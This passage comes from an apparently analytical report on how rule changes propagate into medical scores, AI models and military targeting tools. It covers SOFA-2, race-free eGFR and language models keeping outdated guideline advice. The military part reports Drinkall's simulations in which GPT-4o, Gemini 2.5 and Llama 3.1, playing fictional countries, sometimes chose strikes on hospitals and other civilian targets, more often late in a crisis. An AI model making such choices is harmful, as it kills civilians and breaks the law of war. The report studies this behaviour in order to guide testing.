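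Few companies have used the plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the company would tell users about changes. The researchers could not identify what was keeping other companies from using the plans.

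The FDA (2026) has since asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The comment period closed in October 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper sets no policy. The discussion paper also raises the question of monitoring the general-purpose model a device relies on, since a supplier's update to that model could change the device even if the patients stayed the same.

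### Changing value weights under a plan

These plans suit changes in predictive weights better than changes in value weights. A planned change should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and retraining that reduces false alarms without losing sensitivity clearly meets that standard. Changing a value weight usually makes one kind of error rarer and another more common. For example, raising the NEWS threshold from 5 to 7 reduces false alarms but causes more deteriorations to be missed, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed deterioration is than a false alarm.

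Under a plan like the one for the intensive care alarm, such a change would break the limit on sensitivity and probably need a new application. The limit is still useful because a retrained model can have a different sensitivity at the same threshold. Without the limit, a technical update could accidentally change the balance between misses and false alarms, a value judgment that nobody meant to reopen.

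A manufacturer that expects hospitals to disagree could test the device at several thresholds and ask the FDA to authorise the whole range from the start. A hospital could then change its cost ratio by choosing another authorised setting. Alternatively, the plan could list specific new thresholds, with a test for each, and describe the local conditions that would justify using them. Either way, the manufacturer would have to specify the range before knowing what future committees will want, and the FDA would have to decide how many missed cases are acceptable at the least sensitive setting.

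## Applying a changed rule in medicine

When a medical body changes a rule, someone can edit a fixed risk score to match. A learned system may have no single place to make that edit, because the old rule may have shaped the training records, the model and its instructions.

### The SOFA score in 1996 and 2025

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score describes how badly an intensive care patient's organs are failing. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting), for a total of up to 24. According to *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, a European consensus conference developed the score in 1994, and it appeared in print in 1996.

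The score then stayed the same for 29 years while treatment changed. For example, a patient got 2 points for circulation only when receiving dobutamine or a low dose of dopamine. In hospital data from 2014 to 2023, just 0.9% of patients got 2 points.

A task force of 60 experts wrote the replacement, SOFA-2, as Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rationale and Methodological Approach Underlying the Development of the Sequential Organ Failure*. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, report the data analysis. The work had four main steps:

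1. The experts agreed on definitions of organ failure and drafted new cut-offs, using systematic reviews and repeated rounds of voting.
2. Analysts compared the draft cut-offs with death rates among 2.1 million patients.
3. The experts voted again. They dropped a proposed score for the gut, which had no association with deaths, and one for the immune system, which they did not consider a valid measure of immune failure.
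4. Analysts checked the final score on another 1.2 million patients.

The project's rules prioritized describing organ failure accurately over improving prediction when the data conflicted with the experts' view. Discrimination between patients who died in intensive care and those who survived therefore rose only slightly, from .77 to .79.

The edits were exact, and anyone can apply both versions to the same patient:

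| Reading | Points, 1996 | Points, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen ratio of 250, no breathing support | 2 | 1 |
| 60,000 platelets per microlitre | 2 | 3 |
| Bilirubin of 2.5 mg/dL | 2 | 1 |
| Norepinephrine at 0.05 micrograms per kg per minute | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

In a database of 289,000 American patients, Ranzani and colleagues found that 49% had the same total under SOFA and SOFA-2. The new total was lower for 40%, typically by 3 points, and higher for 11%, typically by 2. The effect varies between places, so a hospital can't assume that its own scores will change as they did elsewhere. In *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (Ono, Uchino and colleagues, 2026), the average total across 134,528 Japanese admissions rose slightly, from 5.64 to 5.81.

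Ono and colleagues also found that each version contains some information that the other lacks. Among patients with the same SOFA-2 total, 9.0% of those whose old total was at least 2 points higher than the new one died in intensive care, compared with 5.0% of those whose old total was at least 2 points lower. Similarly, among patients with the same old total, those with higher new totals died more often.

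### Other rules that depend on SOFA

Many other rules refer to a SOFA total. Suppose a trial admits only patients who score 8 or more. The patient in the table would qualify under the old version but not under the new one, even though the trial's threshold is the same. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, warn that the revision affects trial eligibility, comparisons between hospitals, existing risk models and the standard definition of sepsis. They recommend calculating both scores for a time so that researchers can learn how to convert one to the other.

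The definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 SOFA points. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied it with each version to 74,615 patients with suspected infections in American and Dutch intensive care units:

| Diagnosis | Share of patients | Died in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis under both versions | 45.17% | 15.63% |
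| Sepsis under SOFA-2 only | 6.84% | 9.23% |
| Sepsis under the old SOFA only | 3.54% | 8.31% |
| No sepsis under either | 44.45% | 6.71% |

Switching to SOFA-2 would raise the share of patients diagnosed with sepsis from 48.7% to 52.0%, even if nobody's health had changed. A hospital that tracks its sepsis rate would see a jump that looks like drift. Death rates don't show which version is right about the patients they classify differently, because patients diagnosed only under the old version and those diagnosed only under SOFA-2 both died more often than patients diagnosed under neither.

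Zhu and colleagues advise using both versions of the SOFA score until experts update the sepsis criteria. This works for research, but an alarm needs a rule for the 10.4% of patients on whom the versions disagree. If it sounds when either version indicates sepsis, it will flag 55.6% of patients with suspected infections, compared with 52.0% under SOFA-2 alone.

### Removing race from kidney function estimates

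Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood using an equation based mainly on the level of creatinine, a waste product. This estimate is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. Widely used equations, including one from 2009, contained a coefficient for Black patients. According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, the coefficient came from epidemiological data. ConsultantLive reports that it raised the estimate by about 16–18%, so a Black patient appeared to have healthier kidneys than a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex.

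In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to about 20. Suppose a Black patient has an eGFR of 18 without the coefficient. The coefficient raises it by 16% to 20.9, so the patient doesn't qualify until the value without the coefficient falls to 17.2. If the patient's eGFR is falling by 2 a year, the coefficient delays the start of waiting time by about 1.4 years.

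Researchers learned the race coefficient in the kidney function equation from data, and laboratories then held it fixed. A coefficient can be right on average for a group and still overestimate kidney function in some of its members. People had to decide whether such errors were acceptable and whether race belonged in the equation.

The US National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to review the matter. The board of the US transplant network (OPTN) then changed the rules for the waiting list.

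| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The kidney organisations set up their task force |
| September 2021 | Researchers release a new equation without race |
| June 2022 | OPTN's board bans calculations that include race |
| January 2023 | A rule on restoring lost waiting time takes effect |
| January 2024 | Deadline for transplant programmes to confirm they have applied it |
| September 2025 | Updated requirements for continuing corrections take effect |

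The new equation came 12 years after the 2009 version, and the deadline for correcting the waiting list came 28 months after that. The equation also affects the diagnosis and staging of kidney disease, so changing the transplant rule alone would not have been enough.

### Restoring lost waiting time

*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that the June 2022 ban applied to new registrations but did not help people already on the list. That December, the board approved a second rule, described in OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, which allowed a Black patient's start date to be moved earlier if the old equation had delayed it. Every kidney programme had to tell patients about the rule and submit corrections for all who were eligible, according to an OPTN (2024) monitoring report.

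HealthDay summarises research by Khazanchi and colleagues on the effects. From January 2023 to June 2025, 21,119 patients received corrections, gaining a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the change and then levelled off. A large one-off correction could produce that pattern, because it moves many people up the list at once. The study compared periods before and after the policy, so other changes at the time may have contributed.

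The correction depended on old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 eligible patients at one hospital. Only 109 received extra time, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records and 61 had died, received a transplant or left the list. To recalculate a decision after a rule change, a hospital needs the original measurements, their dates and the version of the rule it used.

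The work also continued after the deadline, and OPTN's board approved updated requirements in June 2025, according to OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025). As with the weights in the lung score, moving some patients up the list moves others down, so even a correction that most people consider fair can disadvantage some patients.

### Models trained under the old rule

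Changing a score does not update the models trained on it. Suppose a hospital trained a sepsis alarm on past patients, using the old SOFA score to decide which of them had sepsis. The alarm will still predict sepsis as the old score defined it. If the hospital recorded everything SOFA-2 needs, it can calculate the new score for the same patients, relabel them and retrain the alarm without waiting for new cases.

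Relabelling is harder when a model learned from human decisions. A model trained on doctors' transplant referrals would have learned the delays that the race coefficient caused, and the records don't show exactly what the doctors would have done under the new equation.

A rule change can also alter a model's inputs. Suppose a model uses eGFR to predict complications after surgery. If the hospital stops adding 16% to Black patients' eGFR, a Black patient's recorded value might fall from 60 to 52, and the model will predict a higher risk although the patient's kidneys haven't changed. The hospital should recalculate the old inputs with the new equation before it refits the model. Otherwise the same eGFR value will mean different things in the training records and in new patients' records.

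### Outdated answers from memory

Language models pose a different problem because much of their medical knowledge comes from text written under earlier guidelines. To test this, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, turned reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the evidence on medical questions, into questions with three possible answers: supported, refuted or not enough information. Their MedChangeQA dataset contains the 512 questions on which a later review reached a different verdict from an earlier one.

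A 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2019 review found that they may reduce the risk, though the benefit could be small and has to be weighed against antibiotic resistance.

Eight models answering from memory gave the outdated verdict on between 32.0% (OLMo 2) and 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the questions. GPT-4o did so on 39.4%.

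These figures are weaker evidence of outdated memory than they may seem, since random guessing among three answers would pick the outdated one a third of the time. The outdated verdict was also "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions, so a model that always gave that answer would match the outdated verdict 46% of the time without having memorized any of the reviews.

Other results from the study are better evidence. On the full set of 16,501 questions, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training data ran into 2023, so missing data can't explain most of that drop. Older reviews also appeared more often than newer ones in OLMo 2's training text, and the models' explanations often cited old reviews. All eight models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current models.

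Vladika and colleagues found that adding even one search result to the question could improve the answers. A hospital would normally go further and give the model the new guideline itself.

### Giving a model the new guideline

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested whether models apply a revision correctly when given the relevant text. The team used GPT-5 to compare old and new versions of clinical guidelines, extract the recommendations that had changed, and check each one in a separate pass. The resulting benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revisions of 12 types, including 541 additions, 116 threshold changes and 75 removals.

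The researchers set up three conditions:

- **Full evidence:** the model received the topic, the old recommendation and supporting passages from the new guideline.
- **Prior only:** it received the topic and the old recommendation.
- **Closed book:** it received only the topic.

The main results come from the full-evidence condition, in which the researchers asked the model to update the old recommendation. GPT-5 then graded each answer on three yes-or-no measures. Recognition means the answer reflects the direction of the change. Clinical correctness means it is consistent with the new recommendation. Full incorporation means it includes every clinically important part of the revision, such as who is eligible, the dose and the strength of the advice.

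Suppose an old guideline recommends a drug for everyone over 65, and the new one says doctors may consider it for people over 50 with diabetes. A model that recommends the drug for everyone over 50 applies the new age limit, but it fails on the other two measures because it leaves out the diabetes requirement and turns an option into a recommendation.

The table shows seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognition | Clinically correct | Full incorporation |
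|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Every model recognised far more revisions than it fully incorporated. The gap was 20.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the study, and between 26.4 and 37.4 for the models with downloadable weights. Larger models in the same family usually gave better answers, but their gap was not significantly smaller. MedGemma still had a gap despite its medical training.

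Full incorporation is a strict standard, and an incomplete answer can still be safe. At least 13.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct but incomplete. More seriously, 8.4% (about 144 recommendations) were clinically wrong, even though the model had passages from the new guideline.

### Leftover advice and missing details

Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small model, was most likely to keep outdated advice when a revision modified an existing recommendation. This happened in 10.7% of changes to the strength or certainty of advice, 10.6% of changes that widened the eligible group and 9.2% of those that narrowed it, compared with 3.0% of entirely new recommendations. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as text length, the model also kept more old content after changes to procedures than after additions.

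When one recommendation replaced another, the model recognised 94.5% of the changes but fully incorporated only 41.1%. It fully incorporated 72.0% of removals. These two incorporation rates are less certain than the overall gap because there were only about 75 revisions of each type and the variation across all 12 types was not statistically significant.

The researchers then told the model to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation:

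| Measure | Standard instructions | Told to prioritise new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Full incorporation | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| Kept outdated advice | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Mixed incompatible old and new advice | 4.5% | 2.7% |

The instruction reduced outdated advice and made slightly more answers correct, but the change in full incorporation was too small to distinguish from chance. This is probably because outdated advice appeared in only 5.9% of the original answers, while 41.5% fell short of full incorporation. Many of the answers that fell short for other reasons left out a condition, gave the wrong strength or applied only part of the change. Full incorporation was also less likely when the new recommendation was long.

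The test itself may have caused some of the omissions. The researchers asked for a concise answer, which could lead a model to drop details. They also ran Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. A hospital could ask the model to list the eligible group, dose, exceptions and strength of advice separately, but the researchers did not test this.

GPT-5 helped to build the benchmark and also graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect both. With GPT-5.6 Sol as a second grader, the gap for Qwen3-4B was 31.4 points, compared with 32.3 with GPT-5. Two doctors also graded 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged that 92.3% recognised the revision and 52.0% fully incorporated it, while GPT-5's grades gave 57.3% for full incorporation. The gap is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of automatic grading, though GPT-5's grades may have been slightly too high. Of the 144 answers the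 doctors considered incomplete, they judged 61 clinically wrong. The sample included extra cases of several difficult types, so these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark.

The study did not include the strongest models available in December 2026. The GPT-5.6 models did much better than the smaller ones, so newer models may do better still, but a hospital would have to test them. In practice, a system also has to find the right guideline and work out which version applies to the patient. ChronoEvo does not include either step, so actual error rates could be higher.

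### Testing a revised rule before it goes live

A general accuracy test can miss a failed update. If the old and new rules agree on 95% of patients, a system that ignores the revision completely can still score 95%. The test therefore needs many cases on which the rules disagree:

1. Write down both versions of the rule, with the date on which the new one takes effect.
2. Collect cases on which the two versions give different answers. Cover every edited clause, values on both sides of each cut-off, and exceptions. For a language model, include plenty of changes to the strength of advice and the eligible group.
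3. Add ordinary cases on which the versions agree.
4. Have clinicians work out the correct answers without using the system. For a points table, a short program can apply both versions to last year's records and list every disagreement.
5. Run the system on all the cases before and after the update. If its answers vary, run each case several times.
6. Check every alarm, eligibility rule and model that uses the result.

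Suppose a hospital tests 200 cases of each kind, and the old system followed the old rule perfectly.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct change | Rules disagree, and the system gives the new answer | 170 of 200 |
| Leftover old behaviour | Rules disagree, and it gives the old answer | 24 of 200 |
| Other error | Rules disagree, and it gives neither answer | 6 of 200 |
| Unwanted change | Rules agree, but a correct answer has become wrong | 6 of 200 |

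The hospital should weight these results by how often each kind of case occurs. If the rules differ on 5% of patients, the old system would make 50 errors per 1,000 patients under the new rule. The updated system would make about 7.5 errors where the rules differ and 28.5 where they agree, for a total of 36. If the rules differ on only 2% of patients, the old system would make 20 errors and the updated one about 32. The update would make the system worse overall, even though it applies the new rule correctly in 85% of the cases the revision affects.

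Totals like these treat all errors as equally harmful. The hospital should apply its value weights to the errors and decide before the test which ones would rule out the update. It also needs enough test cases, because a system that makes no errors in 100 cases could still have an error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. With no errors in 300 cases, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

An edited points table should pass every case, so any failure suggests a mistake in the code or in the expected answers. A language model may have failures that rewriting its instructions can't fix. If the revised rule can be written as a table or a short set of conditions, the hospital can put it in ordinary code and use the model only to collect the readings or explain the result. If the rule depends on clinical judgment, staff should work from the new guideline until the system passes. They should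 also repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, since a new version may revert to an old answer.

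## Applying a changed or disputed rule in military targeting

The law of war requires commanders to compare civilian harm with military advantage but gives no number for making that comparison, whereas a revised medical guideline usually gives doctors the new answer. Armed forces set their own numbers and can change them by issuing an order.

### The law and the rules of engagement

The main duties come from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) highlights three. Under distinction, forces may attack only military objectives. Under precaution, they must take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Proportionality bans attacks on lawful targets if the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and only a "concrete and direct" advantage counts.

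Software needs to treat these duties differently. No amount of military advantage can justify aiming at civilians, so a system should remove civilian targets before it weighs anything. The law has no middle category for objects that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations. Such an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If it qualifies, the harm to civilians who depend on it still counts under proportionality.

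Rules of engagement are a military's own orders about when it may use force and who must approve it. They can be stricter than the law, and they differ between wars and missions. Some set a civilian casualty threshold, which the US military calls a non-combatant casualty value. If planners expect a strike to kill more civilians than the threshold, someone more senior has to approve it.

### Estimating civilian deaths

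Planners forecast the harm with a procedure called collateral damage estimation. In simplified form,

expected deaths = area affected × people per unit of area × share of them likely to die

Suppose a bomb is dangerous within 50 metres, an area of about 0.0079 square kilometres. If the district has 10,000 people per square kilometre by day and a fifth of those in range would die, the estimate is 16 deaths. If twice as many people are there at night, the estimate rises to 31 deaths.

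The inputs are predictive weights, and investigations after strikes can show that they are wrong. Time of day is one example. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises a study of 884 American and coalition air operations between 2007 and 2025, in which night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon civilian protection official, explained that forces may locate a target more easily at home at night, when the family is there too.

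Drift affects these estimates too, for example when displaced families move into a district. Very different risks can also have the same average. An estimate of 16 deaths could mean about 16 every time or a 10% chance of 160, and a threshold on the average does not distinguish between them.

### What a casualty threshold leaves to the commander

According to Drinkall, the threshold was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and reportedly 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Drinkall draws on a 2014 study by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who pieced the figures together from leaked documents and testimony. Strikes above the threshold went to the Secretary of Defence or the President. With a threshold of 30, the commander could approve the example strike by day but would have to refer it at night.

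The threshold is a fixed weight that anyone with the order can read. It determines who decides on a strike, and that person must still make the whole judgment of proportionality. It doesn't set how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, because it doesn't take military advantage into account. If a strike is expected to kill five civilians to destroy an empty truck, the commander must refuse it if the harm is excessive, even though five is below the threshold of 30. A strike expected to kill 40 might be lawful if it would stop an attack on a city.

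It also applies to each strike separately. A hundred strikes estimated at 29 deaths each would total 2,900 expected deaths, and none of the strikes would need a senior official's approval. A force that wants to limit the total also has to keep a running count.

### Changing the threshold

Suppose planners have 100 possible strikes. They expect no civilian deaths from 40 of them, 3 deaths each from 25, 12 each from 20, 25 each from 10, and 60 each from the last 5.

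| Local officers may approve up to | Strikes they may approve | Expected deaths if they approve them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 deaths | 40 | 0 |
| 5 deaths | 65 | 75 |
| 20 deaths | 85 | 315 |
| 30 deaths | 95 | 565 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 20 lets local officers decide on 20 more strikes, with 240 more expected deaths. The software needs no retraining, as with a threshold in medicine. The drawback is that a looser rule takes effect quickly, without any testing that might give people time to object.

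Israel changed its rules on risk to civilians on 7 October 2023, within hours of Hamas's attack. The New York Times (2024), in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, reported that an order issued that day let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only when they expected no civilian harm, and sometimes accepted a risk to as many as five civilians. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said it had followed the law.

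Abraham (2024) described a second adjustable number in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that commanders chose the score above which a person became a target. That choice determined the length of the list, which reached 37,000 names at its peak. The officers said a sample check had found the system right about 90% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. They also said the military accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

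Both accounts depend heavily on unnamed officers. If the accounts are right, one order changed who could appear on the list and another changed how many bystanders could be killed with them, so the two changes multiplied each other's effects. Drinkall warns that thresholds depend on the theatre, period and mission, so we cannot tell which force valued civilian lives more by comparing the Israeli figure of 20 with the American figures of 30 and 35.

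### Training a program on a table of proportionality judgments

Some researchers have tried to learn the proportionality judgment itself. Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands published two such experiments in 2026. Both describe an attack by four features:

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Injury to civilians | Low, medium, high |
| Civilian deaths | Low, medium, high |
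| Damage to civilian objects | Yes, no |
| Military advantage | Low, medium, high |

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 possible cases. An expert rule labels each one proportional or disproportionate. In the first version, injury covers only physical harm, and the rule marks 20 cases disproportionate. In the second, injury includes psychological harm, and the rule marks 22.

Maathuis, in *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, trained a program to reproduce these labels by reinforcement learning. The program sees a random case, answers, and gets +10 if it matches the expert rule and −10 if it does not. It keeps a value *Q* for each answer to each case, and updates it by

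new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [reward + γ × (best *Q* in the next case) − old *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s* is the case, *a* is the answer, α is the size of each step and γ is the weight on later rewards. All the values start at zero. With α at 0.1, the first correct answer to a case raises that answer's value to at least 1 if no value in the next case is below zero. The program usually gives the answer with the higher value but sometimes picks at random, so it tries both.

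In this experiment the next case is random whatever the program answers, so the term with γ adds the same amount, on average, to the value of both answers. With γ at 0.9, the values would settle near 100 for a correct answer and 80 for a wrong one. The difference of 20 is the gap between the two rewards, so the program learns a list of labels, one case at a time.

The other paper, Maathuis's *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, tried two more methods on the same 54 cases. SARSA updates its values like Q-learning, but uses the answer the program actually gives next, even if it is random, instead of the best answer. PPO keeps a probability for each answer and raises the probability of answers that earn more than expected, with a limit of about 10% on the change it rewards in any one update. The last row below is calculated from the number of cases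 with each label.

| Method | Correct, physical harm only | Correct, psychological harm included | Training rounds before rewards levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 100% | 100% | About 100, then 200 |
| PPO | 100% | 100% | About 600, then 800 |
| SARSA | About 44% | About 41% | About 100, then 200 |
| Always answering "proportional" | 63% | 59% | – |

SARSA did worse than a program that approves every attack. Maathuis attributes this to bias in SARSA's updates and too little exploration, but the reported results are inconsistent. With 44% accuracy, SARSA should have lost an average of 1.2 points per case. Yet its reward levelled off at about +48 per round, close to that of the methods that were always right. The reward and the accuracy can't both come from the same policy on randomly chosen cases, so the result is poor evidence about SARSA.

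### Whether the learned version adapts

Maathuis's experiments don't support the claim that reinforcement learning is a way to build systems that adapt to changing battlefields and to new ethical ideas about harm. The expert rule already existed as a complete table of 54 answers, and the program was rewarded for copying it, so at best it could reproduce the table.

When the rule changed, the number of disproportionate cases rose from 20 to 22, so a person might have had to edit as few as two entries in the table. The learned version needed retraining. For Q-learning, Maathuis also had to search for new settings and ended up with a smaller step size and more random answers. PPO kept its settings but took about 800 rounds to learn the new table. The second paper says PPO coped with an expanded set of cases, but there were 54 cases both times, and only the meaning of one feature and some labels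 had changed.

The results also do not show how the programs would judge an unfamiliar attack, because Maathuis tested them on the cases they had trained on. The Q-learning program would have to guess on a new case, since both possible answers would still have a value of zero. Maathuis acknowledges that the programs may have overfitted and proposes a next step of using neural networks, which can apply what they learn to new cases.

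A better test would train the learner on 44 of the 54 labels and check its answers on the other ten. It should compare the learner with a rule that more civilian harm never makes an attack more proportionate and more military advantage never makes it less so. That rule would fill some gaps without training, much as requiring monotonic tables did when researchers redesigned the Hamlet Evaluation System. The test should also use detailed descriptions of attacks, because most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether an advantage is "medium" or "high", and in these experiments someone had already decided that.

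Lawyers disagree about how far psychological harm counts as injury under the treaty. Without using reinforcement learning, a force that has not settled the question could run both tables, accept the answers that are the same in both, and send the few that differ to a legal adviser.

### Language models choosing targets

Language models can respond to situations that nobody has listed in advance, but they have implicit value weights of their own. Drinkall ran 90 simulated air conflicts to compare these weights in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model. On each of 14 turns, every country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, and its next prompt included a summary of the results. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

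Half of the 30 actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as railway stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian strike a death toll by averaging the deaths in three real attacks from the previous decade. The tolls ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, and military strikes had none.

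| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average toll per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average toll per strike, turns 5–9 | 22.9 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Average toll per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

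The average tolls cover only dual-use and civilian strikes. Llama 3.1 attacked civilians in significantly more simulations than Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4o. It also chose significantly more civilian strikes in total than Gemini 2.5, but GPT-4o's total was too uncertain to distinguish from either model's. The models hardly differed on dual-use strikes. The region made little difference, although Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose more dual-use strikes in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea.

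In each simulation, six countries could each take three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions in total, so even Llama 3.1 targeted civilians in only about 1.4% of them. Still, two-thirds of its simulations included at least one such strike. A short test could easily miss a fault this rare.

The average toll across all three models rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A small change in the choice of targets could produce this rise. If 20 strikes have an average toll of 15, replacing one of them with a strike on a hospital, which has a toll of 210, raises the average to about 25. Drinkall also found that civilian strikes became more frequent later in the simulations. Testers should therefore run a planning tool through a long crisis, because its answer to a single question would resemble those from the calmer early turns.

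The study is weaker evidence about proportionality than about distinction. It did not measure the military advantage of any strike, so it can't show whether the civilian harm was excessive. It had no comparison group of human officers, and offering so many strikes may have encouraged the models to use them. All three models are far behind the best ones available in December 2026. Drinkall's broader point still holds for newer models. A force that picks a model for planning also adopts that model's tolerance for civilian harm, even if nobody at headquarters chose it. A useful extension would test how well casualty limits from 0 to 30 in the prompt control the models' choices.

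### Whether proportionality can be a number

If proportionality were a formula, an attack would be unlawful when

expected civilian harm > *k* × military advantage

where *k* is the harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Critics of this idea point out that military advantage has no unit. The value of destroying a bridge depends on which army needs to cross it next week. Even with a unit, people would disagree about *k*. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing campaign there. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander unlikely to give the two sides of the comparison the same relative values, and expected commanders from different backgrounds to disagree in close cases.

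The committee relied on the judgment of a "reasonable military commander". The tribunal used a similar test in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

This standard limits what a system can learn from records, because whether an attack is lawful depends on what the commander could have expected. An attack expected to kill 2 people may be lawful even if it kills 20, and one expected to kill 200 for a trivial gain is unlawful even if everyone escapes. Casualty records can therefore improve estimates of deaths, but they can't be used to label attacks as excessive. Past approvals are also poor labels, because they reflect the thresholds and habits of the time. Matching a tool to one commander's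 values, as the In the Moment programme does for triage, would not meet the standard either, because that commander may be unreasonable.

Supporters of numbers can make the more modest argument that arithmetic exposes inconsistency. Suppose a commander accepts 10 expected deaths to destroy a radar and refuses 4 to destroy a fuel depot. If the commander applied the same *k* both times, the radar must be worth more than 2.5 times as much as the depot. A legal adviser can ask whether the commander believes that, even if nobody agrees on *k*. A good answer might be that the depot was easy to replace.

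The case is stronger for explicit limits that can stop or refer a strike but never approve one. A tired officer can apply such a limit in seconds, and an investigator can later check whether the officer did. The danger is that people start to read "refer anything above 20" as "20 is acceptable" and use the number in place of the judgment it was meant to protect. Auditors can look for warning signs in the records, such as a cluster of estimates at 18, 19 and 20 with few at 21 or 22, which would suggest that planners were adjusting their estimates to avoid a referral.

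A limit can also depend on the harm already done. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary on the Iran war, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would need a threshold for grave harm, but people could set that threshold without agreeing on how many deaths a given target can justify.

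### When a retrained tool needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross extends these reviews to existing weapons when a state's modifications alter their function.

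Decision support tools are a harder case. A program that displays a map hardly counts as a weapon, whereas one that ranks targets may be part of a method of warfare. A force can avoid much of this argument by reviewing every tool that affects who gets attacked. It then has to decide which updates reopen the review:

| Change | New legal review? | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New population figures, same method | Usually not | Estimates against investigated strikes |
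| Detector retrained for new terrain | Yes, if the setting or the errors differ from those already reviewed | Civilians and civilian vehicles marked as military |
| Different casualty threshold | A lawyer should review the order, and the software too if the number is outside the tested range | Every target that moves between approval levels |
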